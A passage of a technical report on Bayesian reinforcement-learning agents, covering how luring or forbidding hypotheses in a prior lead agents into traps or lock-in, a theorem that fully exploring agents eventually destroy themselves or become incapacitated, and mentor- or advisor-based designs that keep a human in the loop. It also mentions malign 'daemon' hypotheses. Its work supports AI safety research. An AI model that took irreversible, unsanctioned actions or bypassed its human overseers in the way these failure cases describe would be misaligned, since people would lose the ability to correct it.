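| Forbidding | May obey it for ever if its weight is large | Obeys it until a draw leads to the forbidden action | Ignores it if another plausible hypothesis promises more |
| Luring | Follows it if weight times promise is large enough | Follows it in proportion to its weight | Follows the largest promise at once, until a contradiction |
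| Delayed | Compares weight times promise when the date comes | May draw it in any block, before or after the date | Waits for the date if this promises most, then acts on it |

Threats like the one in the dogmatic prior don't deter an optimistic agent, because a prediction of ruin never raises the value expected under a hypothesis. If the forbidden action is better than the alternatives, the true hypothesis assigns it a higher value, and the agent tries it unless some hypothesis assigns an even higher value to another action. Sunehag and Hutter observe that optimistic agents check whether a policy is as good as it might be, not whether something is bad.

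An optimistic agent can act on a hypothesis long before the change that the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the agent considers only B, which is true, and D, the hypothesis that the door becomes safe to open at step 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the start is about 0.50002 under D and 0.5 under B. This difference is enough for the agent to act on D from the first step until it opens the door at step 1,000.

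Whether a low weight on G keeps the agent from acting on it depends on what counts as plausible. In the 2012 rule, the agent compares only how well hypotheses fit the history. G and B fit a thousand steps in the room equally well, so G stays plausible even if a prior would give it a weight of one in a billion. The 2015 paper also mentions an alternative that removes hypotheses with a low posterior weight. With a cutoff of 0.01, an agent that gives G a weight of 0.001 never opens the door. That is safe if B is true, but if G is true, the agent has excluded the true hypothesis from the start and never leaves the room.

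### When a lure is useful

A luring hypothesis can also free a Bayes-optimal agent from lock-in. Sunehag and Hutter describe a row of six states. The agent starts at the left end, where the reward is 0. The next four states give −1 per step, and the last gives either 1 or −1 per step, depending on which of two hypotheses is true. With equal weights and a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the end has an unnormalised expected value of about −1.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never goes. If the agent also gives a weight of 0.1 to a false hypothesis under which the last state gives 10, and 0.45 to each of the other two, the expected value of the walk rises to about 4.9 and the agent goes. If the last state really gives 1, the false hypothesis has led the agent to the best policy. If it really gives −1, the agent walks back and loses about 6.1 in discounted reward over the whole trip.

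This example illustrates a theorem in the same paper. A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the true environment positive weight converges to optimal behaviour if, from some step onwards, the optimal value under its mixture is always at least the optimal value in the true environment. Mixtures seldom meet this condition. At the door, for example, when G is true and has a weight of 0.05, the optimal value is 0.5 under the mixture and 1 in the true environment.

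The paper also studies an agent that has several mixtures and acts on whichever predicts the most reward. If one mixture gives G a weight of 0.05 and another gives it 0.6, opening the door has a value of 0.6 under the second, so the agent opens it. Convergence now requires only one of the mixtures to predict enough reward at each step, though all must give the truth positive weight. Sunehag and Hutter suggest building the mixtures from several reference machines that seem natural, which would make the choice of any single machine less important.

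Sunehag and Hutter also defend optimism as a form of rationality. On the classical view, an agent that accepts a bet because it expects to gain should reject the reverse bet. They allow the agent to accept either side. Their agent has a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and accepts a bet if any of them makes it favourable. They point out that when an agent learns a bet's outcome only by accepting it, refusing every doubtful bet leaves it ignorant, and that what it learns early can improve later choices. Opening the door is a bet of this kind, but it leaves no later choices to improve.

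Optimism still limits exploration. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8, another between 0.2 and 0.85, and a third between 0 and 0.3. If all values in each range are equally likely, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the first option, with a mean of 0.75. An optimistic agent tries the second because it might return 0.85. It never tries the third, although an agent that explores purely for information might.

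### One safe arm and one unknown arm

Leike and colleagues compare only the Bayes-optimal agent and Thompson sampling on their bandit problems, but the optimist's behaviour there follows directly from its rule. With the same numbers as before, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.995, and one of a hundred equally likely arms gives 1. Under every hypothesis, some arm gives a reward of 1 per step, so the optimist tries the unknown arms in a fixed order and leaves each wrong one after a single pull. Like Thompson sampling, it never pulls the safe arm.

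The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and averages over the hundred possible positions of the best arm.

| Rule | Average loss compared with always pulling the best arm | Normalised value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.005 per step, for ever | 0.995 |
| Optimistic | About 50 in total | 0.63 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | About 50 in total | 0.63 |
| Thompson sampling, blocks of 459 steps | About 22,700 in total | 0.01 |

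The last row differs so much because the agent pulls each wrong arm for a whole block instead of once.

Exploring collects more reward over a long enough life. The optimistic agent's total reward passes the Bayes-optimal agent's after about 9,900 steps, and Thompson sampling with blocks passes it after about 4.5 million. But if each wrong arm were a trap that ended all reward, both exploring agents would lose everything on their first pull with probability 0.99, while the Bayes-optimal agent would still lose only 0.005 per step.

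### The argument over efficiency

Research on Markov decision processes also compares Thompson sampling with optimism, but in terms of how much data and computation each needs. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) showed that regret bounds for certain optimistic algorithms carry over to Thompson sampling. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), Osband and Van Roy argued that sampling is usually better in practice.

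*Why Is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* studies tasks in fixed-length episodes, with finitely many states and actions. Its first theorem covers every optimistic algorithm whose regret bound is proved in the standard way. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the regret of Thompson sampling is at most about twice the bound for such an algorithm. An optimistic algorithm needs an explicit set of plausible environments to choose its actions, but Thompson sampling doesn't, so it matches the bound for the best set anyone could devise, up to that factor.

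Existing optimistic algorithms often use sets that are too large. They put a separate margin of error around each estimate and assume the best case for all of them at once. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of 100 states, and the agent knows the reward in each to within about 0.1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average reward is uncertain by only about 0.01. An agent that adds 0.1 to every estimate overrates the action by 0.1, ten times the uncertainty in the average. With $S$ states the factor is $\sqrt{S}$. Tighter sets exist, but for a related class of bandit problems, finding the most promising member of such a set can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Thompson sampling only has to solve one sampled environment at a time.

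Osband and Van Roy tested this on chains of up to 100 states, where an agent earns nothing on average unless it moves right at every step of an episode. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds for up to ten million episodes. Thompson sampling learned the best policy in every run, and even on fairly short chains it was many orders of magnitude more efficient than UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm. These chains were much harder than typical draws from the prior, so the result does not depend on a favourable prior in the way the theorem does.

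These results don't address deception. The agent starts afresh in every episode, so a mistake in one can't harm it in later ones. The theorem also averages over the prior, so an environment that the prior makes very improbable barely affects the result, however badly the agent does there. A bad prior can make the true environment that improbable while predicting a severe penalty for the actions that would reveal it.

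Later work found that Thompson sampling can be too cautious. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example where it does not select promising models aggressively enough, and corrects this by giving extra weight to models that predict high rewards. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) explains that if most of the weight is on models that underrate an unexplored action, the agent may try that action too rarely to correct the error. This explanation also fits a forbidding hypothesis.

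In the door example, suppose the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by $e^{5V}$, where $V$ is the value that hypothesis promises, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. A 0.05 chance of drawing G rises to 0.39, and a 0.001 chance rises to about 0.012. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) tested this kind of correction on eleven benchmarks and found that larger bonuses help when the posterior samples are accurate but hurt when sampling noise dominates.

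An agent can also draw several hypotheses and act on the most promising one. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) describes algorithms that do this for the transition probabilities of Markov decision processes. One draw gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and as the number of draws grows, the agent behaves more like an optimist that considers every hypothesis with positive weight. With ten draws at the door, the chance of drawing G at least once is 0.40 if G has a weight of 0.05, and about 0.01 if it has a weight of 0.001. The extra draws make the agent escape a false threat sooner, but if B is true, they also make it enter the trap sooner by the same factor.

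## Why an agent that must learn every environment enters traps

If B is true, opening the door brings ruin, but a Thompson sampling agent still opens it sooner or later, and an optimistic agent opens it at once. No exploration rule can reliably open the door when G is true and leave it closed when B is true, because the agent sees the same room in both cases.

### Two environments with the actions swapped

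*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two environments. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps taking action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it receives 0 forever, whatever it does afterwards. The second environment is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged.

An agent's first reward shows which environment it is in, but if its first action was wrong, it is already trapped. Choosing that action at random doesn't help. An agent that begins with $a$ with probability $q$ is trapped with probability $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second, and one of these probabilities is at least one half. In that environment, its expected regret after $m$ steps is at least $m/2$, so no algorithm does well in both environments, as in HeavenHell.

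Research on regret usually avoids the problem of traps by assuming there are none or by dividing time into episodes. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed under these assumptions to achieve low regret for a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve. In Kosoy's pair of environments, an agent can pick its first action at random and repeat it if it yields reward. This agent is asymptotically optimal in both, even if it picks the fatal action, because the best attainable value from then on is 0, which is also the agent's value.

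The standard measures only how well the agent does from its current position onward, so it ignores any loss from having reached a bad position. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it enters a "hell" it can't leave. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with permanent mistakes. Kosoy's pair supports this view, since no agent could meet a standard that also counted the first mistake. One common definition of regret in episodic learning likewise compares the agent with the best policy for the current episode and takes the agent's actions in earlier episodes as given.

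This lenient standard doesn't require an agent to take part in any particular disaster, but Leike and colleagues observe that an agent that meets it must test every trap, since one of them could hold "hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in their 2020 paper on curiosity.

### Destroyed, or unable to be destroyed

The theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent will, with probability one, eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's own destruction.

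An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed policy would cause the event within $k$ steps with probability above some $\varepsilon > 0$. The event doesn't have to be the agent's goal, and the agent doesn't have to have learned that the policy leads to it. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. The theorem holds whether destruction means that all future rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a human who read the history would agree that the agent had been destroyed.

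The paper calls an agent incapacitated if destruction stops being accessible to it. If the agent in the room can also bolt the door permanently, and does so before opening it, it can no longer ruin itself that way, and the theorem is satisfied. "Incapacitated" seems too strong for the loss of one door. The word fits better when the event includes every route to destruction, since an autopilot with no way to crash the plane can have little control over it.

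### The "try everything" lemma

The proof depends on a lemma about strongly optimal agents, which are agents whose gap goes to zero with probability one. For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, and any number of steps $m$, such an agent will infinitely often follow $\pi$ for $m$ steps from that situation, with probability one.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues construct an environment $\nu_m^n$ for each $m$ and $n$. It behaves like the true environment until the agent has followed $\pi$ for $m$ steps from the situation $n$ times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. If the true environment is computable, so is $\nu_m^n$, and the agent must be optimal in it too.

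Suppose first that $m = 1$, and that the agent takes the step $n-1$ times and never again. It then sees what it would see in $\nu_1^n$, so it behaves the same way there. But whenever the situation recurs in $\nu_1^n$, one more step would bring a value of 1, and the agent gets less. The gap therefore recurs infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality.

The proof handles longer tests by adding one step at a time. The agent takes the first step of $\pi$ infinitely often, so it infinitely often reaches a point where the second step would bring the maximum reward in some $\nu_2^n$. It must therefore take the second step infinitely often too, and the same reasoning extends to any $m$.

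The environments $\nu_m^n$ are what this report calls luring hypotheses. They fit everything the agent has seen and falsely predict the highest possible reward for an action that may be worthless or fatal. They are also delayed, by a number of attempts rather than until a fixed time. After $n$ failed attempts, the agent has refuted the first $n$ of them, but the next one still fits the history. An agent that must be optimal in every computable environment has to test them one after another for as long as it can.

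The theorem follows quickly. If destruction remains accessible, the agent follows the dangerous policy again and again, and each separate attempt destroys it with probability above $\varepsilon$. The probability that it survives $N$ attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is just under one half after 69 attempts and just under 1% after 459. At the door, one attempt is enough. G is the environment $\nu_1^1$ for the policy of opening the door, because it matches B until the agent opens the door once and then gives a reward of 1 forever.

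### The no-heaven assumption

The lemma requires the agent's value in the true environment to stay below the maximum. Formally, with probability one,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_t) < 1$$

Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. An agent whose value approaches 1, the maximum, has nothing to gain from testing any hypothesis.

The assumption does allow the maximum reward to occur infinitely often. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step for a hundred steps, then 0 for a hundred, and so on forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value never rises above about 0.73.

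Kosoy's pair violates the assumption because the safe action gives the maximum reward. An agent that survives its first step there never needs to try the other action. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.5, as staying in the room does, the agent would need to check whether the other action gave more. Designers could therefore stop exploration by giving the agent near-maximal reward forever and making sure that it recognises this. Cohen and colleagues remark that this would basically freeze the agent's policy, so it would hardly be learning any more.

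### Does the theorem cover Thompson sampling?

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, so the strong version of the theorem doesn't apply to it. A second version covers weakly optimal agents, whose gap goes to zero on average over time. In this version, the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. A situation is regular if it takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

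Cohen and colleagues apply the weak version to Thompson sampling, which they describe as weakly asymptotically optimal. They had described it the same way in their 2019 paper on Inq, as had Aslanides and colleagues in 2017. Both papers by Cohen and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues for this, but that paper proves only convergence in mean, which does not imply weak optimality. It explicitly leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, as does Leike's thesis. No proof seems to have appeared since.

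Despite this mismatch, convergence in mean supports much of the same argument. Suppose that, with positive probability, an agent regularly returns to a situation where one step would bring the maximum reward in $\nu_1^n$, but eventually stops taking that step. Then its expected gap in $\nu_1^n$, averaged over time, stays above zero. An agent that is optimal in mean can't behave this way, because if the expected gap at step $t$ goes to zero, so does its average over time.

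The published proof of the weak version has a separate problem with tests of more than one step. It shows that an agent can't regularly be one step short of a test that it never completes again. The proof's conclusion that the agent is in that position only finitely often doesn't follow, because something that happens at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on happens infinitely often but not regularly.

A longer test is still not a problem if the whole plan is worth more in $\nu_m^n$ than continuing to collect the safe reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a safe reward of 0.5, a plan with 68 unrewarded steps before the maximum is worth about 0.505, so an agent that is weakly optimal or optimal in mean can't neglect it forever. With 69 unrewarded steps, the plan is worth slightly less than 0.5, and the proof would need another argument. However, Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling,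 BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma even without the No Heaven Assumption.

### Exploring for information instead

BayesExp and Inq normally follow the Bayes-optimal policy and explore by choosing the actions they expect to learn the most from. Neither ever follows a policy chosen for a single hypothesis.

*AIXIjs* describes BayesExp as tracking two values, the expected reward and the expected information gain. Information gain measures how far the posterior weights move from their current values. When the highest expected information gain of any plan is above a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows that plan for a whole effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent never permanently ignores an untested action.

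As with Inq, a prior with finite entropy limits how much the agent can learn and so keeps exploration rare. With 10 bits of initial uncertainty and a fixed threshold of 0.01 bits, the agent would begin at most 1,000 bursts of exploration on average, where the average is taken under its own beliefs. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon grows slowly enough compared with the agent's age and the threshold does not fall too quickly.

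Inq is strongly optimal when its horizon is bounded, so the strong version of the theorem applies to it directly.

Neither method avoids the door. If G has a weight of 0.05 and B has 0.95, opening the door settles the question and has an expected information gain of

$$0.05\,\ln\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95\,\ln\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.20$$

in natural units, or about 0.29 bits. While the door is closed, this number can't change. BayesExp opens the door once its threshold falls below it. Inq, with its exploration constant set to 1, takes the one-step expedition through the door with a probability of about 0.2 at each step.

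Information seekers may even take actions that no hypothesis recommends. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses both predict zero reward forever behind a second door, but one predicts a red light there and the other a blue one. Opening this door has an expected information gain of one bit (about 0.69 nats), which is more than the first door offers. The table shows what each agent does at each door if it considers only the two hypotheses about that door.

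| Agent | Door with G at 0.05 and B at 0.95 | Door that both hypotheses call ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never opens it | Never opens it |
| Thompson sampling, blocks of 459 steps | Opens it after about 8,700 steps on average | Never opens it |
| BayesExp | Opens it once the threshold is below 0.20 | Opens it once the threshold is below 0.69 |
| Inq, exploration constant 1 | Opens it within about 5 steps on average | Opens it within about 2 steps on average |

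The same curiosity is useful in a world without traps. Cohen and colleagues compared Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in mazes. BayesExp did about as well as Inq on both grids, and both beat Thompson sampling on the larger one. Because Inq and BayesExp seek information, they always had a reason to visit new cells, even when there was no visible reward within the planner's six steps.

The ranking mattered little once the maze contained traps. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each cell of a 10-by-10 grid contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. With that trap probability, an agent that enters ten new cells without any warning has about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap.

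### From a complete cure to exposure

A complete cure for lock-in would make the agent's value approach the optimum whichever hypothesis is true. At the door, four premises are enough to show that this leads to ruin:

1. The agent must become optimal, at least in mean, in every environment in its class.
2. The class contains both B and G, which look the same until the agent opens the door.
3. The door stays available.
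4. B is true.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent never opens the door. Since the two worlds look the same until it does, $p$ is the same in both. In G's world, an agent in front of a closed door could have a value of 1, but its actual value is at most 0.5 plus half the probability that it will ever open the door. Its expected gap is therefore at least

$$\frac{p}{2}$$

at every step. The first premise requires this gap to go to zero, so $p$ must be zero, and the agent opens the door with probability one in B's world too.

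This calculation doesn't depend on Thompson sampling or any other exploration rule. A compromise also achieves little. An agent that has a 99% chance of never opening the door in B's world has an expected gap of at least 0.495 forever in G's world, where the largest possible gap is 0.5. Prior weights can change how soon the agent opens the door, but they can't change this trade-off.

A designer can limit the danger by running the agent for a limited time, since the theorem does not specify when the disaster happens. If G has a weight of 0.001, a Thompson sampling agent has about a 10% chance of opening the door in its first 100 blocks, and the designer could switch it off after that. But if G is true, the agent will probably not have found that out.

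### A smaller class

A designer could reject the second premise by removing G from the class. The agent would then stay in the room whether B or G is true. It loses nothing by staying if B is true, but if G is true, it can never sample the correct hypothesis.

Two environments are enough to produce the problem at the door, so making the class small doesn't suffice. The designer has to exclude environments that wrongly predict reward for fatal actions and keep those that correctly predict reward for unfamiliar ones. The agent's own data can't separate the two groups before it tries the actions. If every hypothesis in the class predicts that a fall from a roof is fatal, the class is safe for a robot on a roof, but only because someone already knew that such falls are fatal.

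### Recoverability

If every mistake can be repaired, the fourth premise is false and the agent loses only time by testing. But the environment determines whether mistakes can be repaired, and the agent can't change that by exploring differently. Kosoy names spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as tasks where an irreversible mistake would be unacceptable and a simulation may not capture everything that matters.

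Wrongly assuming that an agent can always recover is also worse than most simplifications. Cohen and colleagues compare it with assuming that noise follows a normal distribution, which often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse when the assumption is wrong. An algorithm that assumes it can always recover doesn't account for the failures that matter most.

Sometimes people can make an environment recoverable for a while. Cohen and colleagues give the example of parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. During this time, the child should learn enough to judge which unknown dangers not to test later, but a child who had to become optimal in every computable world could never stop testing them.

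### Outside knowledge

Kosoy concludes that an agent can't avoid traps without prior knowledge of its environment. For any task that people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, so the difficulty is giving it to the agent. Designers can write it down as a formal specification, or they can involve a person while the agent learns. Kosoy finds the second option especially attractive because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise.

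A warning doesn't remove the conflict if the agent must still be optimal in every computable environment. Suppose a sign on the door reads "ruin". Some computable environment has the same sign and a reward of 1 behind the door, so the calculation with $p$ applies again, with that environment in place of G. The same argument applies to a window that shows ruin, or to a warning from an adviser who has been right a thousand times. Such evidence may lower the weight of the hypothesis that the door is good, but an agent that must be optimal under that hypothesis too still has to open the door eventually.

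The warning can protect the agent only if the agent is allowed to trust it, which means the agent may remain wrong forever in worlds where the warning is false. Kosoy's algorithm and Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, are both designed to accept this limit, and they leave some decisions to an adviser or mentor whom the designers trust to avoid traps.

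## Ways to check a sampled hypothesis before it acts

Kosoy's agent still samples a hypothesis from its posterior and plans with it for a block of steps, but before each action it checks whether another plausible hypothesis rules that action out. If one does, the agent lets an advisor choose the action for that step, then learns from what the advisor did and what happened next.

This ends the deadlock between G and B at the door, because an advisor who knows about the door may open it if G is true but never opens it if B is true.

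### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's method, each hypothesis has two parts, a model of the environment and a model of the advisor. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-term value still attainable.
- The advisor takes an action that is optimal in the long term with a probability above some minimum $p$.

The designer has to use outside knowledge to choose a class in which both conditions hold under every hypothesis, not just the true one. The class can't include a hypothesis under which the door leads to ruin and the advisor might open it anyway.

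The algorithm starts with equal weights on $N$ hypotheses and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the current weights and plan with its optimal policy for a block of $T$ steps.
2. Before each action, go through all hypotheses with positive weight. If the advisor would never take this action in the current state under one of them, delegate the step. Otherwise, take the action.
3. Update the weights on the new state and, after a delegation, on the advisor's action.
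4. Set every weight that has fallen below a threshold $\eta$ to zero, and rescale the rest.

This agent stops following a sampled hypothesis that loses all its weight partway through a block, unlike the agent of Leike and colleagues. For the rest of the block, it takes any action that all the remaining hypotheses allow, or delegates if there is no such action.

As long as the true hypothesis keeps its weight, the agent acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action, and the real advisor never enters a trap. The agent therefore avoids traps even if a luring hypothesis has a weight of 0.9. At worst, it wastes time on actions that do no lasting harm.

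Suppose G and B start with equal weights, the threshold is 0.01, and under G the advisor opens the door with probability 0.1 at each step. When the agent draws B, it stays in the room, which both hypotheses allow. When it draws G, it plans to open the door, but B rules this out, so the agent delegates to the advisor.

If G is true, the advisor opens the door after ten delegated steps on average. That action has probability zero under B, so the agent rejects B before it sees the reward. If B is true, the advisor always stays, and each delegated step lowers the odds of G by a tenth. After 44 delegated steps, the weight of G drops below 0.01, the agent discards it, and the door stays closed permanently.

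The method can still fail when G is true. The advisor stays 44 times in a row with probability $0.9^{44}$, or about 1%, in which case the agent discards G and never leaves the room.

### A veto that the advisor can break

Under this rule, any hypothesis that forbids an action keeps the agent from taking it until the hypothesis's weight falls below the threshold. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.02 can rule out an action that is best under all the others. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the same hypothesis would determine the agent's policy in only about one block in fifty.

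But the veto also depends on the hypothesis correctly predicting that the advisor never takes the forbidden action. If that action is the only optimal one, the advisor takes it with probability greater than $p$ each time the agent delegates in that state, so the veto lasts for fewer than $1/p$ such delegations on average.

How soon the agent asks still depends on the random draw, because at the door it delegates only in blocks for which it has drawn G. Every surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least the threshold $\eta$, so the agent needs at most $1/\eta$ draws on average to get G, or 100 draws if $\eta = 0.01$. A dogmatic prior can't raise this limit, because the threshold removes any hypothesis with a lower weight. If it removes the true hypothesis, however, the guarantee is lost.

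### The number of delegations and the regret

The bound on delegations comes from counting information. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, and each delegation reduces it by some minimum amount on average. The average number of delegations, leaving aside runs in which the agent discards the truth, is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\left(1+p\,(1-p)^{1/p-1}\right)}$$

With ten hypotheses, two actions, $p = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is about 6,060 delegations. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 9%. Lowering the threshold $\eta$ to 0.001 reduces this maximum probability to 0.9% but raises the bound to about 60,600 delegations.

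To get low regret, Kosoy lets the threshold shrink in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and the blocks grow in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The normalised regret, which includes the full loss from falling into a trap, is then at most a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent plans over a period 100 times as long but makes only about 3.2 times as many delegations.

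The constants are large, however, and the regret bound grows like $N^{3/2}$. With the same ten hypotheses, two actions and $p = 0.1$, and under favourable assumptions about everything else, the bound is below 1, the largest possible regret, only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 28 million steps.

Always delegating wouldn't give low regret either, because the advisor doesn't have to be good. In a bandit problem without traps, an advisor who picks arms at random meets both conditions if $p$ is small enough. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would lose a constant share of the reward forever.

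The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states. All hypotheses share one known reward function, and the agent always observes the current state. Unless that state includes a clock, no hypothesis in the class can predict that the environment will change on a certain date, so the class excludes most delayed hypotheses. The designer must also set the parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

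Kosoy's agent can take an action in a state without having seen the advisor take it there, if every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter rule, that the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there, which would be useless in environments where no state recurs.

### Harm that the advisor's actions do not reveal

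Kosoy discussed the limits of this approach in comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the imitation paper. Kosoy said that the condition that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake is easy to relax if such mistakes are much rarer than optimal actions, but that other problems are harder to solve.

An action that is safe for the advisor may not be safe for the agent, because the two actions are different physical events. If a door led to ruin only when the agent opened it, an agent that saw the advisor open it safely would wrongly conclude that it could do the same. Kosoy also points out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

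Kosoy uses the term "non-Cartesian daemons" for malign hypotheses that do harm through the physical side effects of computing them. Checking the agent's actions doesn't help against these, because the harm happens while the agent is still choosing an action. The best remedy Kosoy knows of is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### Letting a mentor explore

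Mentee, the agent in the curiosity paper, doesn't sample hypotheses. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, and it explores by letting a mentor act. It works in any computable environment if its effective horizon is bounded.

At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor acted for the next one, two, three or more steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. Inq uses a similar formula, but applies it to the most informative plan available rather than to what the mentor is likely to do.

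Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If G is true but has a low weight, and the mentor never opens the door, Mentee may stay in the room forever. A high-weight hypothesis that forbids an action can therefore keep Mentee from taking it until the mentor does.

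A luring hypothesis can still lead Mentee into a trap. Suppose B is true but Mentee gives G a weight of 0.6. Opening the door is then worth 0.6 under the mixture, so Mentee opens it at the first step on which it doesn't defer. A mentor who has stayed in the room a thousand times can't prevent this, because Mentee's prior treats the environment and the mentor's policy as independent, so the mentor's behaviour isn't evidence about the door. Kosoy's hypotheses, by contrast, link the environment and the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it may destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

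Mentee was tested in the maze with traps where Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq had all failed. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor or any of the three other agents. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

The maze was a favourable test, though, because Mentee's prior gave an agent that maximises expected reward good reason to keep out of unexplored cells. The prior assigned each of these cells a one-in-four chance of containing a trap, which took away 30 units of reward per step, while a dispenser gave 0.75 on average. The experiment doesn't show what Mentee would do with a prior that underestimated the danger.

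### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own plans cautious too. Their agent ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and takes them in that order until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value under any of these hypotheses is highest:

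$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of hypotheses it has taken. The rule is modelled on Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, but it minimizes over hypotheses instead of maximizing.

Suppose B is true but has a weight of only 0.05, while G has 0.95. A Bayes-optimal agent opens the door, and a Thompson sampling agent probably does so in its first block. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.96$ considers both hypotheses. Its worst-case value is 0 for opening the door and 0.5 for staying, so it stays. With $\beta = 0.9$, it would consider only G and open the door.

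This design still uses posterior sampling, but to decide when the agent should ask its mentor for help. At each step, the agent samples a hypothesis about the world and a model of the mentor, then computes the value the sampled mentor would achieve in the sampled world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the real mentor acts instead. The agent also defers to the mentor if its worst-case value is zero.

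For example, suppose G has a weight of 0.05 and B 0.95, and $\beta$ is still 0.96. The agent thinks it equally likely that the mentor would open the door at once or never open it, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. It then asks with probability

$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.00625$$

per step, or about once in 160 steps. If the mentor stays, the agent rules out the mentor-model that opens the door at once, and it never asks about the door again.

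Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be something that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent will never be the first to cause it, so $E$ happens only if the mentor brings it about. $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c$ is the relative weight of one particular false hypothesis.

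That hypothesis matches the truth until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. It is a forbidding hypothesis, like the threat in the dogmatic prior. This type of hypothesis locks in a Bayes-optimal agent, but here it serves as protection. No evidence can separate it from the truth before $E$ happens, so it keeps its share of the weight. If $\beta$ is high enough, it is always in the set the agent considers, so the worst case for causing $E$ is zero reward, and the agent chooses something else or asks.

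The class only has to contain the matching hypothesis, which it does if a program within the class's limits on time and memory could recognise $E$. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001 and the false one is ten bits longer, so that $c = 2^{-10}$, the agent must cover all but about a hundred-millionth of its posterior weight to get a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true hypothesis gains weight before the agent takes over.

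The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. If G is true and the mentor never opens the door, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never open it either. Pessimism protects the agent from being lured into unprecedented traps, but it also means that any hypothesis in the set that predicts a bad outcome from an action can block that action, and only the mentor can remove the block by taking the action.

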